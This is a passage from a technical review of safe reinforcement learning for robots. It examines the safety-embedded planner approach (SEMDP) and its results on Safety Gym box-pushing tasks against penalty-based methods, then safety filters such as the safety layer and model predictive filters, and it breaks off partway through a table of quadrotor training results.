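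5. The robot therefore avoids all hazards, even when an untrained policy picks subgoals at random. This relies on step 4 and premise 3.
6. The cost is therefore zero in every episode, for every policy the agent could have. This relies on step 5.
7. The agent can therefore maximise reward alone, using an ordinary algorithm such as SAC. This relies on step 6, and through it on all three premises.

Step 7 holds because every available policy satisfies the constraint, so the constraint doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. The agent therefore needs no cost critic or penalty weight, and it no longer has to trade reward against safety during learning. Yang and colleagues expect this to make training safer and more stable.

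Premise 1 is an assumption about the task. Yang and colleagues assume that obstacles stay still, that a sensor gives their approximate positions, and that the robot can tell which objects incur a cost when touched. They acknowledge that knowing the cost function before training is a strong assumption that other safe learning methods do not make.

In the master's thesis *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision Making*, first author Yang (2023) argues for premise 2 by pointing out that a robot at rest outside the margin always has at least one safe plan, which is to stay where it is. If all 30 waypoints equal p and all velocities are zero, the path starts in the right place, is perfectly smooth and is as far from every obstacle as the robot already is. The optimizer starts its search from this stationary path and can return it if it finds nothing better. Yang therefore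 describes the waypoints as safe regardless of which subgoal the agent picks.

A moving robot cannot stop instantly, so it may be unable to follow the stationary path. Yang and colleagues' project page therefore limits the guarantee to a robot in a "safe and quasi-static configuration", which roughly means that it moves slowly enough for its momentum not to matter. The stationary path also doesn't help if the robot is already inside the margin. So besides a safe start, the guarantee requires each plan to leave the robot in a state from which the next safe plan exists.

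*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) shows how to meet this requirement for a moving robot arm. Its agent also chooses intermediate goals, which are target positions for the arm's joints. The arm takes the next step of its intended motion only if the planner can verify that the step is safe and that a failsafe trajectory, which ends in a safe state, will be available afterwards. If this check fails, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed. The check covers every movement a nearby person could make. If the models of the arm and the person are correct, an arm that starts with a verified failsafe trajectory will therefore always have one, so premise 2 holds indefinitely.

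Premise 3 depends on the follower's training. The optimizer does not check whether the robot can take a given curve at its current speed, and the follower learned to reach single targets, not to stay on a path. The wide margin makes small steering errors harmless but does not prevent larger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest, as future work, a planner that includes the robot's dynamics.

Other methods that divide the work in this way also have conditional guarantees. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025), a high-level policy chooses a skill for each agent, and a low-level controller executes it under constraints designed to keep the agent in a set of safe states. The safety theorem shows that the method is safe if the controller satisfies these constraints, but not that the controller always can. Like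 premise 2, that has to be established separately.

### What happens when λ is fixed

Premise 2 requires the optimizer to keep raising λ until the path is safe. Yang and colleagues do this when they test finished policies, but during training they keep λ fixed and limit the optimizer to ten steps per plan. They say this speeds up computation and allows more exploration, and they accept that some violations result.

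The saving in computation is considerable. The agents train for nine million steps with a new plan every ten steps, or about 900,000 plans per run. At the test-time average of 0.76 seconds per plan, planning alone would take about 190 hours per run if the computer made one plan at a time.

A simplified example shows what a fixed λ does to the path. Consider only the last waypoint, and suppose that the agent has put the subgoal exactly at an obstacle's centre. The distance d from the waypoint to the centre is then also its distance to the subgoal. With a margin of 0.5 m, the optimizer minimises

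d² + λ(0.5 − d)².

Setting the derivative 2d − 2λ(0.5 − d) to zero gives

d = 0.5λ/(1 + λ).

| λ | Distance from the centre | Distance inside the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| 4 | 0.40 m | 0.10 m |
| 9 | 0.45 m | 0.05 m |
| 99 | 0.495 m | 0.005 m |

The waypoint approaches the edge of the margin as λ grows, but never reaches it at any finite λ. Near the edge, the slope of the obstacle term is close to zero while the subgoal still pulls the waypoint inwards, so the two balance somewhere inside the margin. In this case, even an optimizer that raises λ must leave a tiny error or return a different path, such as the stationary one.

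A waypoint inside the margin is a violation only if it is also inside the hazard. Suppose the hazard has a radius of 0.3 m. At λ = 4, the waypoint is 0.40 m from the centre, so it is outside. But the agent could pick a subgoal on the far side of the hazard, 1 m from its centre. If the waypoint stays on the robot's side, the optimizer minimises (1 + d)² + λ(0.5 − d)², which gives d = (0.5λ − 1)/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, this is 0.20 m, which is inside the hazard. With λ fixed, whether the plan is safe therefore depends on which subgoal the agent picks, so step 4 of the argument no longer holds.

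This simplified example leaves out the start-position and smoothness constraints and the other 29 waypoints, all of which affect where a real path ends. But the basic trade-off remains, because a planner with a fixed λ is itself a penalty method that exchanges distance from obstacles for progress towards the subgoal at a constant rate.

It still has an important advantage over the penalties in the previous section, because it penalises a position the robot has not yet reached, using a formula the designer wrote in advance. Even an untrained agent benefits from this, so a fixed λ should prevent many early violations, though not all.

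The remaining violations are harder for the agent to unlearn than in a CMDP, because the SEMDP assumes there will be no costs (step 6) and so gives the agent no cost signal. If a subgoal leads the robot through the edge of a hazard and saves time, the agent records only the higher reward and becomes more likely to choose similar subgoals. Yang's results are consistent with this. Finished policies tested with a fixed λ earned more reward than with an adjusted one, but had an average cost of 0.02 to 0.23 per episode instead of zero. Yang explains that the robot sometimes took a shorter route through an unsafe area.

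### Earlier uses of planners as actions

In 1993, about thirty years before the SEMDP, Singh, Barto and colleagues proposed designing the action space to make exploration safer, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal quickly without touching the walls. They computed two controllers in advance, one that steered the robot directly away from walls and one that steered it parallel to them. The agent chose only the proportions in which to mix the two. At a wall, any mixture points away from it, so a robot that can change direction instantly never hits one.

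Singh and colleagues note that the guarantee does not strictly hold for their simulated robot because its acceleration was limited. They also trained an agent that controlled the acceleration directly. It hit the walls more than 200 times and needed over 20,000 trials to match what the mixing agent achieved in 100, although the direct agent's final solution was 6% better. The paper gives no crash count for the mixing agent, so the size of the safety benefit is unclear.

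Later work used complete motion planners, mainly to help agents explore. In *ReLMoGen* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses where a mobile robot should drive or where its arm should push, and a motion planner finds a collision-free path to that point. The tasks include opening doors, closing cabinets and tucking chairs under a table. Xia and colleagues call the result a "lifted" decision process, in which the actions are subgoals and the reward is the sum of the rewards along the path. The SEMDP uses the same construction.

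The benefit was large on tasks that require a long sequence of correct movements. When the robot had to push a door open to reach a room, the better version of ReLMoGen succeeded in 97% of trials on average, while SAC with direct joint control never succeeded. Random subgoals take the robot to distant parts of a building, while random joint movements keep it near its starting point. Xia and colleagues made avoiding collisions part of the task, rather than a separate safety objective, by ending the episode when the robot's body collided. Their experiments measured success and efficiency.

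Yamada, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments*, combined a motion planner with direct control. When the agent chooses a large joint movement, the planner finds a collision-free path. The robot executes small movements directly, because tasks such as inserting a table leg require contact. The planner does not check these small movements, so this design does not guarantee that every action is safe. Yamada and colleagues measured safety by the contact forces of trained policies on successful runs. These forces were low, but they do not show how many collisions occurred during training.

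*Where to go next* (Brito, Everett and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the SEMDP by making collision avoidance an explicit constraint. The agent recommends a subgoal to a robot moving among pedestrians, and a planner that includes the robot's dynamics finds the motor commands. The planner enforces a minimum distance from the nearest pedestrians at every step of its plan, but only if a feasible solution exists. There may be no feasible solution in a crowd, and standing still does not guarantee safety when other people are moving. The reward still includes a penalty for collisions, so the agent can learn to avoid subgoals that leave the planner without a solution.

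The subgoal action space and the planner that avoids obstacles therefore both predate Yang and colleagues, who used the combination to solve a CMDP. In their method, the agent maximises reward and the optimizer handles the constraint. This required a definition of danger that goes beyond physical contact, because a planner that checked only for solid objects would send the robot straight through the hazards in Safety Gym.

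The constraint also changes what happens when the agent picks an impossible subgoal. In ReLMoGen, the robot does nothing if the planner finds no path. Yamada and colleagues tried this for targets that collided with an obstacle, and their agent learned neither of the two tasks they tested. It learned both when the program instead moved such targets back towards the robot until they were free of collisions. The SEMDP has a similar effect because its optimisation treats closeness to the subgoal as the objective and safety as the constraint. The robot can still move and gather experience after a poor choice, which matters most early in training, when most choices are poor.

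## What did the experiments with a safety-embedded planner find in training and at deployment?

Yang and colleagues tested the SEMDP on Safety Gym's Push task against several penalty-based methods. They report that the agent with the planner took fewer unsafe steps during training, though it still took some. After training, it averaged between 0 and 0.48 unsafe steps per episode and completed the task more often than any other method.

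### Robots, budget and competing methods

The experiments used four robots: Point and Car from Safety Gym, and two that Yang and colleagues added, Mass and the four-legged Ant. All four attempted level 1 of the task, and Point and Car also attempted level 2, for a total of six tasks with names such as PointPush1. The robot incurs a cost when it is in a hazard, but the box does not.

The budget was 0 instead of the customary 25, and each method trained with four random seeds. Three of the five main competitors were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. The fourth, Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), splits CPO's update into two steps, first computing an improved policy and then training the neural network to imitate it. The fifth, Safety Editor, comes from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022). One policy proposes an action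 that should earn a high reward, and a second edits the action to reduce future cost. The editor has no planner or map, so it must learn from violations which actions to edit.

The SEMDP agents trained for 9 million steps, after the follower had trained for 1 million. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods trained for 60 million steps on five of the tasks and 10 million on AntPush1. Safety Editor and CVPO trained for 10 million steps on every task.

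### Violations during training

Yang and colleagues present the training results as smoothed curves of cost per episode, without cumulative totals. They attribute the SEMDP's remaining violations to the fixed λ. The SEMDP's advantage probably does not hold against every competitor throughout training. On AntPush1, four of the five competitors ended with zero-cost policies, so the SEMDP may well have had more violations than they did late in training.

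Yang's thesis has the only printed figures for unsafe steps with a fixed λ, and they cover only the finished policies, which took 0.02 to 0.23 unsafe steps per episode. A training run of nine million steps is 9,000 full-length episodes, so at these rates it would include about 180 to 2,070 unsafe steps. The real totals were probably higher, because the tests left out the random variation that the agent uses to explore. At the customary limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, the total would be 225,000.

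Even a small difference between curves can therefore matter. The cost axis in Yang's version of the figure extends to 70 unsafe steps per episode, so an average of 1 would be barely visible, yet it would add up to 9,000 violations over 9,000 episodes. The curves support the claim that the planner reduced violations, but it is hard to estimate from them by how much.

The safety claims in the abstract changed between versions. On the project page, Yang and colleagues claim "fewer safety violations during training than previous work" and no violations at inference, when the finished policy is in use. Yang makes the same two claims in the thesis abstract. The published abstract mentions only "near-zero safety violations during inference", although the paper still reports lower training costs. The change from "no" to "near-zero" fits the results. The thesis covers three Push tasks, all with zero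 cost at deployment, while the paper adds AntPush1 and the two level 2 tasks, where some violations occurred.

Because λ was fixed, none of the reported training runs tests the full safety argument. Adjusting λ during training would plausibly have brought violations close to zero, as it did for the finished policies. However, an early policy picks stranger subgoals than a finished one and may bring the robot into situations that the finished policy avoids.

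### Success and cost after training

The optimizer adjusted λ for the final evaluation. Each entry below gives the percentage of episodes in which the box reached the goal, and then the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

| Task | SEMDP | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | Safety Editor | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 55% / 0.00 | 11% / 28.00 | 1% / 1.41 | 5% / 0.00 | 2% / 3.01 | 0% / 0.80 |
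| PointPush1 | 84% / 0.00 | 77% / 5.04 | 0% / 8.34 | 8% / 1.39 | 3% / 4.03 | 0% / 4.90 |
| CarPush1 | 88% / 0.00 | 83% / 14.44 | 2% / 2.28 | 11% / 3.64 | 5% / 0.47 | 1% / 23.50 |
| AntPush1 | 79% / 0.48 | 2% / 9.35 | 0% / 0.00 | 0% / 0.00 | 0% / 0.00 | 0% / 0.00 |
| PointPush2 | 57% / 0.00 | 40% / 27.40 | 3% / 4.81 | 2% / 4.73 | 1% / 0.44 | 0% / 17.60 |
| CarPush2 | 58% / 0.25 | 38% / 41.58 | 1% / 54.02 | 0% / 7.28 | 1% / 1.29 | 0% / 43.62 |

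The SEMDP had the highest success rate on all six tasks and zero cost on four of them. Four competitors had a lower cost on AntPush1 but never completed the task. Their average rewards were between −0.02 and 0.24, which means the robot and box made almost no progress. Yang and colleagues ended Ant episodes when the robot flipped over and could not recover, so some robots may have avoided hazards by falling before they reached any.

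Low safety cost also came with little progress in PointPush1. If the goal stays in place, the rewards over an episode add up to the total decrease in two distances, from robot to box and from box to goal. PPO-Lagrangian never completed the task and had an average reward of −5.61, so the sum of the two distances grew by more than five metres on average. The robot had probably learned to drive away from the box and the hazards around it.

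CPO was the only competitor that often completed the task. On PointPush1, its success rate was 7 percentage points below the SEMDP's, and it averaged about five unsafe steps per episode. That average understates how unsafe CPO was, because these episodes ended when the box reached the goal. In a second set of tests, the robot continued for 1,000 steps, with a new goal after each success. CPO's cost rose to 16.45, while the SEMDP's stayed at zero. Their rewards, 5.47 for CPO and 5.29 for the SEMDP, were effectively tied, since the same study reports 5.69 for the SEMDP elsewhere.

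On PointPush1, the planner's advantage depends on the cost budget. Under the customary budget of 25, both methods comply and earn about the same reward, so the planner has no clear advantage, but under a budget of 0 only the SEMDP complies. On CarPush1 the planner has the advantage under both budgets, because CPO's cost in the longer tests was 30.35 and its reward was lower.

Yang and colleagues also report that their planner's success rate on the level 2 tasks was about 20 times that of the strongest baselines with similar safety. On PointPush2, this is correct against PPO-Lagrangian, which had a 3% success rate compared with the planner's 57%. The comparison leaves out CPO, which succeeded in 40% of episodes but had a cost of 27.40. The planner therefore improved on CPO mostly in safety and on the other methods mostly in task success.

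The zeros in the table do not establish that the policy satisfies a hard constraint. Each policy ran for 50 episodes, so four seeds give 200 episodes per task. Even with no violations in 200 independent episodes, the true share of episodes with a violation could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The non-zero averages are also ambiguous, because a cost of 0.48 could come from brief errors in many episodes or from long stays in a hazard in a few.

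One of the competitors' results looks doubtful. In the longer tests on CarPush1, CVPO had a higher reward than CPO (5.34 versus 4.40), but it completed the task in only 1% of the shorter episodes, compared with 83% for CPO. These numbers are hard to reconcile because a robot that never gets the box to the goal cannot earn more than the sum of the two starting distances.

### Which part of the system prevents violations?

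Unlike an ordinary penalty-based agent, the SEMDP chooses subgoals and has a trained follower and a planner. Yang and colleagues changed these parts separately to find out which one was responsible for the results. The entries below give reward and cost in the longer tests.

| Version | MassPush1 | PointPush1 | CarPush1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMDP | 4.31 / 0.00 | 5.69 / 0.00 | 4.57 / 0.00 |
| Learned goal-reacher replaces planner | 14.62 / 40.25 | −0.87 / 24.16 | 0.18 / 6.75 |
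| PPO-Lagrangian | −2.26 / 2.60 | −5.61 / 6.61 | −2.34 / 3.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with trained follower | not applicable | 0.16 / 1.41 | 0.15 / 5.58 |
| SEMDP with true obstacle positions | 10.00 / 0.00 | 5.70 / 0.00 | 5.33 / 0.00 |

The most informative change was to replace the planner with a neural network. The high-level agent still used SAC to choose subgoals, but it now relied on a low-level policy that had been trained with PPO-Lagrangian to reach random targets while avoiding obstacles. Costs rose to 40.25, 24.16 and 6.75 unsafe steps per episode. The low-level policy's cost had never reached zero during its own training, and the high-level agent received no cost signal that could have taught it to avoid difficult subgoals.

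This result shows that splitting the task into subgoals is not enough to make the agent safe. It is weaker evidence that only a planner would work, because the replacement used one of the worst-performing methods in the main comparison. A stronger learned component might do better. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, for example, also uses a learned world model to check imagined low-level trajectories for unsafe states.

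The follower does not explain the results either. The Mass robot has no trained follower, yet the SEMDP outperformed the other methods on MassPush1. When Yang and colleagues gave PPO-Lagrangian a trained follower on the other two robots, its reward rose from clearly negative to slightly above zero, but its cost on CarPush1 also rose, from 3.17 to 5.58. The follower helped the robot move to a chosen point, but nothing prevented the agent from choosing a point whose direct path crossed a hazard.

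When the planner received the true obstacle positions instead of approximate ones, the reward on MassPush1 more than doubled, from 4.31 to 10.00. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the Mass robot's simple movement, which leaves perception as its main source of error. The reward on PointPush1 hardly changed. On CarPush1 it rose from 4.57 to 5.33, but this may be due to chance, because two results for the unmodified SEMDP on that task differed by more (4.57 and 6.47). The cost was zero with and without the true positions, which suggests that the planner's safety margin was wide enough to cover the sensor errors in these tests.

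The margin can be changed after training. With a smaller margin, the robot tended to earn more reward and incur more cost. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.3 m upwards on PointPush1 and CarPush1, and report that the SEMDP kept its advantage over CPO and the two Lagrangian methods at every value. Its advantage on these tasks therefore does not depend on one carefully chosen margin.

Yang and colleagues report two further comparisons only as training curves. In the Goal task, where the robot has no box to push, the SEMDP had the lowest cost and a reward they call "relatively high". The other comparison is with the safety layer, a method introduced by Dalal and colleagues in 2018 that learns a model of the immediate cost of each action and uses it to correct unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues trained this cost model on one million steps of random actions and then combined it with SAC on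 PointPush1. The combination did no better than the SEMDP on reward or cost, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost model. This test covers one task and again compares a given definition of danger with a learned one.

### The robot arm

Yang and colleagues also built a physical version of the Push task. A Franka Panda robot arm moved its fingertip in a plane to push a box around marked hazards and a pillar to a goal. They trained the policy in a simulator adapted to the real set-up and transferred it to the arm without further training. A program converted the positions of the real objects into the kind of lidar readings the policy had received in simulation.

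The SEMDP and TRPO-Lagrangian each ran on the same ten layouts, with 60 time steps per attempt. The SEMDP pushed the box to the goal in eight attempts and TRPO-Lagrangian in none. Both had zero cost. In its two failed attempts, the SEMDP ran out of time or got stuck around obstacles. Under TRPO-Lagrangian, the arm moved towards the box but could not push it to the goal, much as in simulation.

The real-arm result is good evidence that the learned subgoals and the planner still work together outside the simulator. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the penalty-based policy was just as safe and ten attempts are too few to detect rare violations. Yang and colleagues chose TRPO-Lagrangian for the comparison as the best baseline in simulation. CPO would have been a more informative choice, because it completed the task far more often but violated the constraint more. The arm also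 did no exploration, so the experiment provides no data on training violations with real hardware.

### Was the comparison fair?

Unlike its main competitors, the planner was given a formula for identifying dangerous positions. Yu and colleagues treat learning without such knowledge as a separate setting, in which an agent can meet its budget only eventually. The SEMDP's lower training costs are therefore partly a result of this information.

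The difference is smaller for obstacle positions, because the planner in the main experiments used the same kind of imprecise lidar data as the policy. Only the version with true positions had better information. But no competing method received the distance formula, for example as a penalty for coming near a hazard or as training data for its cost critic. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from planning and how much from knowing the formula. For a designer who already knows the formula, this distinction may matter little, since the planner is a practical way to use it.

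Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero budget also made the Lagrangian methods perform significantly worse, which they attribute to unstable training. With a zero budget, the multiplier can never fall, which may also have made the agents too cautious. A zero budget is a reasonable standard if every violation is unacceptable, but researchers can train an algorithm with a small positive budget and still evaluate it against zero.

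Safety Editor's results in its original study show how much the set-up can matter. Yu and colleagues allowed one unsafe step in 2,000, or half a step per full-length episode. To score the agent, they divided its success rate by that of unconstrained SAC, which ignores safety, and lowered the score if the agent exceeded this limit. Safety Editor scored 1.55 on PointPush1 and 1.01 on CarPush1, so it succeeded at least as often as SAC. In the SEMDP study, the same method succeeded in 3% and 5% of episodes.

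The two studies differed in their sensors as well as their budgets. Safety Gym's standard lidar divides the surroundings into 16 directions and detects only the centres of objects. Yu and colleagues thought this made very low violation rates hard to reach, so they replaced it with a 64-direction lidar that also detects shapes. The standard lidar limits the SEMDP's planner less, because the planner's safety formula requires only the distance to each obstacle's centre. The two studies therefore do not show whether the budget, the lidar or something else caused Safety Editor's poor results.

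The low budget probably does not fully explain PPO-Lagrangian's failure. Yu and colleagues' experiments used better lidar and a positive budget, yet PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.00 and 0.01 on the same two tasks, while SAC-Lagrangian scored 0.60 and 0.74. The SEMDP also uses SAC, but its main comparison did not include SAC-Lagrangian, so some of its reported advantage over PPO-Lagrangian may come from the underlying learning algorithm.

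In the final evaluation, CPO and the two Lagrangian methods did worse than the high-level SEMDP agent on five tasks, despite training for more than six times as many steps. Comparing total training violations after such different numbers of steps would be misleading. Yang's version of the curves avoids this problem by ending at 10 million steps for every method.

### Later experiments with the same division of labour

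No one seems to have directly replicated the SEMDP experiments by late 2026, but several groups have tested learned subgoals with a separate controller for safety. The closest evidence on training comes from Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*. They trained teams of simulated vehicles and drones to reach targets without colliding. A learned policy gives each robot a subgoal, and a fixed controller turns the subgoal into motor commands. The controller changes any command that would bring the robot too close to a neighbour, and the minimum distance it enforces grows with the robot's braking distance.

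Guo and colleagues plotted the safety rate, the share of robots that stay safe for an entire run, throughout training. With their method, it stayed close to 100% from the start, while agents with fixed penalties or Lagrange multipliers were often unsafe early on. Fewer than 2% of robots using their method had violations, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the time between control updates, the limit on how many neighbours the controller considers, and incomplete observations. If violations were independent, even a rate of 1% per robot would mean a violation in about 3% of runs with three robots.

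Their ablation separates the controller's contribution from that of learning. A simple rule that drove each robot straight towards its target kept between 32% and 74% of robots safe, depending on the task. Adding the safety controller, still without any learning, raised this to between 97% and nearly 100%. Learned subgoals raised safety only slightly further but greatly improved coordination. In a task where the robots had to spread out over several targets, the success rate rose from 49% to 87%. This supports the idea that a fixed controller can provide most of the safety before the agent has learned anything.

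However, Guo and colleagues consider their method less suitable for tasks with complex physical contact, such as transporting objects. The box-pushing experiments therefore remain unusual in using a planner for safety while the agent learns to handle contact. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) proposes a similar structure for teams of agents. The agents learn to select targets, and a predictive controller enforces the constraints during training and execution. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) builds safety into the actions without a path planner. Its agent steers a hovering quadcopter by choosing from a finite set of control settings, each of which the designers have certified to keep the system within safe limits.

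Moving obstacles are a harder test, and the SEMDP assumes there are none. *OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026) combined SAC subgoals with a controller that predicts the motion of the robot and nearby obstacles. Across 500 test episodes in five simulated scenarios, the robot reached its goal in 77.4% and collided or left the permitted area in 19.2%. It succeeded in 98% of episodes with only static obstacles, but in 56% with four static and seven moving obstacles.

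The controller assumes that each obstacle will keep its current velocity, but the obstacles in these tests could change speed or direction and did not react to the robot. The controller's main optimization failed to return an acceptable solution in 3.94% of its calculations. The program then tried a simpler plan and braked if that failed too, but an obstacle could still hit the stationary robot. Hajizadeh and colleagues therefore treat some subgoals as less safe than others. They penalise the agent for collisions and failed optimizations, and tell it whether any optimization failed while the robot pursued the previous subgoal. Giving the agent this information raised the success rate from 70.6% to 77.4%.

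## How do other ways of restricting actions compare with penalties during training?

In most research on restricting actions, the agent still chooses motor commands, but a *safety filter* checks each proposed action and changes it if it could lead to a violation. In experiments, agents with a filter usually had far fewer violations during training than agents without one, and some had none. The results depend on how far ahead the filter checks and how well its model matches the robot. In one study, an agent with a filter still failed early in training.

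*FAITH* (2026), a paper on filters for systems with many state variables, distinguishes enforcing safety in the learning objective from enforcing it on the executed action. Fixed penalties, Lagrangian methods, and methods that alternate between increasing reward and reducing cost all put safety in the objective. Safety and task performance then compete within the same policy, so an update that makes the robot safer can undo progress on the task. A filter acts on the action the policy has chosen, so it can protect the robot before the policy has learned anything.

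### Replacement, projection and masking

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sorted 47 earlier studies with hard safety guarantees by whether they replace, project or mask the agent's actions.

Suppose a car can steer up to 30° to either side. An obstacle lies ahead, and the car avoids it only if it steers between 10° and 30° to the left. The agent's policy proposes 5° to the right.

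| Method | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | Steers at a random angle between 10° and 30° left |
| Replacement with a fallback policy | Follows a backup controller, for example 30° left |
| Projection | Steers 10° left, the safe angle closest to the proposal |
| Masking | Steers at an angle that the policy picks from the safe range alone |

A *fallback policy* is a controller that the designers trust to keep the system safe, such as one that brakes to a stop. It is often the only practical replacement when the computer has no time to work out all the safe actions.

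Projection replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action, so many different proposals become the same action. Every steering angle from 10° left to 30° right becomes exactly 10° left, so an exploring agent often drives as close to the danger as the filter permits. Krasowski and colleagues found that this tends to leave few safe actions at the next step, which makes another correction likely.

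Masking is simplest when the agent chooses from a list of discrete actions, as in most masking research. If the car has seven steering settings, 10° apart, the mask removes the four unsafe ones and scales up the probabilities of the other three so they add up to 1. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scale the full range down to the safe range. The proposal of 5° right lies 35/60 of the way from the far left to the far right, so the car steers 35/60 of the way across the safe range, at about 18° left. The same formula changes safe proposals too, turning 20° left into about 27° left. Their version requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so it would not cover this example.

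All of these methods need a test of whether an action is safe. To guarantee safety, the test may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. A safe action must lead to a state that is free of violations and has another safe action available. The states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system safe forever form the *recoverable safe set*, which control theorists call a controlled-invariant set. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in this set.

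Some methods blend actions instead. One baseline in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) is a weighted sum of the agent's action and a safe controller's action, with weights that depend on the situation. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar mix of two controllers in 1993.

The SEMDP changes what an action means instead of correcting it, so it does not belong to any of these categories. Its agent chooses subgoals, so the planner has no motor command to reject. Masking by rescaling is the most similar, because the same output leads to different steering angles in different states. But with rescaling, the agent still chooses a steering angle for a single step, while a subgoal determines a path that the robot follows for ten steps.

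The two designs are much alike for the learning algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues show that replacing an unsafe action is equivalent to changing the environment so that proposing that action has the consequences of its replacement. The filter becomes part of the environment, as the trajectory optimizer does in the SEMDP. Engineers can add a filter to an existing agent without changing its action space, which is a practical advantage. They can also count the filter's corrections and subtract a *correction penalty* from the reward for each one, which is not possible in the SEMDP because it makes no corrections.

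### Checking one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced a projection method called the safety layer. It monitors a measurable quantity c that must stay at or below a limit C, such as the temperature in a data centre or a ball's position in a box. The layer predicts the quantity's next value as

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

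where a is the action and g(s) describes how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity in state s. A small neural network computes g(s). Dalal and colleagues trained it beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task.

The layer then executes the action closest to the proposal whose predicted value is within the limit. If at most one limit matters at a time, this has a simple solution:

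safe action = a − λg(s), where λ = max(0, [c(s) + g(s)·a − C] / [g(s)·g(s)]).

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball 0.1 before the next decision. The agent proposes a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. Then λ = (0.95 − 0.9)/0.1² = 5, and the layer reduces the velocity to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to the limit. As in the Lagrangian method, λ is a multiplier that rises with the excess, but the layer recalculates it for every action from the predicted excess instead of past ones.

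Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, using ten random seeds each. The agent with the layer had no violations in any run. They compared it with agents penalised for coming close to a boundary, trying six widths for the penalised zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and no width was best for all tasks. They counted violations in an evaluation episode after each training episode, so the totals track safety throughout learning but do not directly count violations in the agent's exploratory episodes.

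Looking one step ahead is enough for the ball, because the agent sets its velocity directly and can stop it at once, but it is not enough for a robot with momentum. For example, a robot driving towards a wall at 2 m/s that can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop. If the robot chooses a new command every 0.1 s, a filter that only checks whether it will hit the wall within the next step will not intervene until the wall is about 0.2 m away, nearly a second after the collision became unavoidable.

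Dalal and colleagues recognise that actions can have long-term effects and that their goal may be impossible in general. They rely on systems in which adjusting one or a few actions is enough, and they leave a margin for inertia. For the spaceship, which the agent controls through its engines, they set the limit 0.05 units from each wall of a corridor 1 unit wide. A wide enough margin can prevent collisions, but it has to suit the robot's highest possible speed. In the example above, the margin would have to be about 2 m, which would also keep a slow robot 2 m from every wall.

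### Model predictive safety filters

A model predictive safety filter avoids the need for such a wide margin by simulating ahead. At every step, it does the following:

1. It receives the current state and the agent's proposed command.
2. Using a model of the robot's dynamics, it searches for sequences of commands that keep the robot within its limits for the next H steps and bring it to a *terminal set*. This is a region in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
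3. It selects the sequence whose first command is closest to the agent's proposal.
4. The robot executes this first command, and the filter plans again at the next step.

For a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles, the terminal set could be all positions where it is stopped outside the hazards. Suppose the robot from the previous example is 2.15 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². After 0.1 s, the robot would be 1.945 m from the wall but need 2.205 m to stop. Coasting would also fail, since the robot would have 1.95 m left and need 2 m. The filter therefore brakes at about 0.25 m/s², the mildest command that passes. The one-step check would have allowed the robot to accelerate.

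The terminal set also ensures that a valid plan exists at the next step, because the filter can add one command from the terminal controller to the end of the remaining old plan. If the search fails for numerical reasons, the robot can keep following the old plan. To allow for errors in the model, the filter predicts a range of possible states and requires all of them to be within the limits. The guarantee holds as long as the robot starts in a state with a valid plan and the model's error never exceeds the assumed bound.

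A model predictive filter accepts a command only if the robot can still reach a safe stop afterwards. This closes a gap in the SEMDP's safety argument, which covers only slow-moving robots, but the check requires a model of the robot's dynamics.

### Training violations on a quadrotor

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how much such a filter reduces violations while an agent learns. They trained a simulated quadrotor drone to fly a figure eight in five seconds, with limits on its position, speed, tilt and rotation. They trained each version of the agent with PPO, using five random seeds.

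Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed training in three ways. The filter corrected the agent's commands before the drone executed them. A correction penalty reduced the reward by α times the squared size of each correction. *Safe resets* ensured that every episode started in a state from which the filter could find a valid plan. Without these resets, a drone might start within its limits but already be flying towards the edge too fast to stop.

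The baseline agents had none of these changes. Each lost a fixed amount β of reward at every step in violation, with β = 0 for the agent without a penalty. In a second experiment, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained agents in a more realistic simulation before testing them on a real Crazyflie drone. The table shows the percentage of training steps in violation, with the variation after the ±.

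| Training method | First simulation | Simulation for the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.8 ± 6.6 | 47.7 ± 14.6 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.01 | 78.0 ± 5.4 | not tested |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.1 | 67.0 ± 4.2 | not tested |
| Fixed penalty, β = 1 | 74.5 ± 9.9 | 14.3 ± 12.8 |
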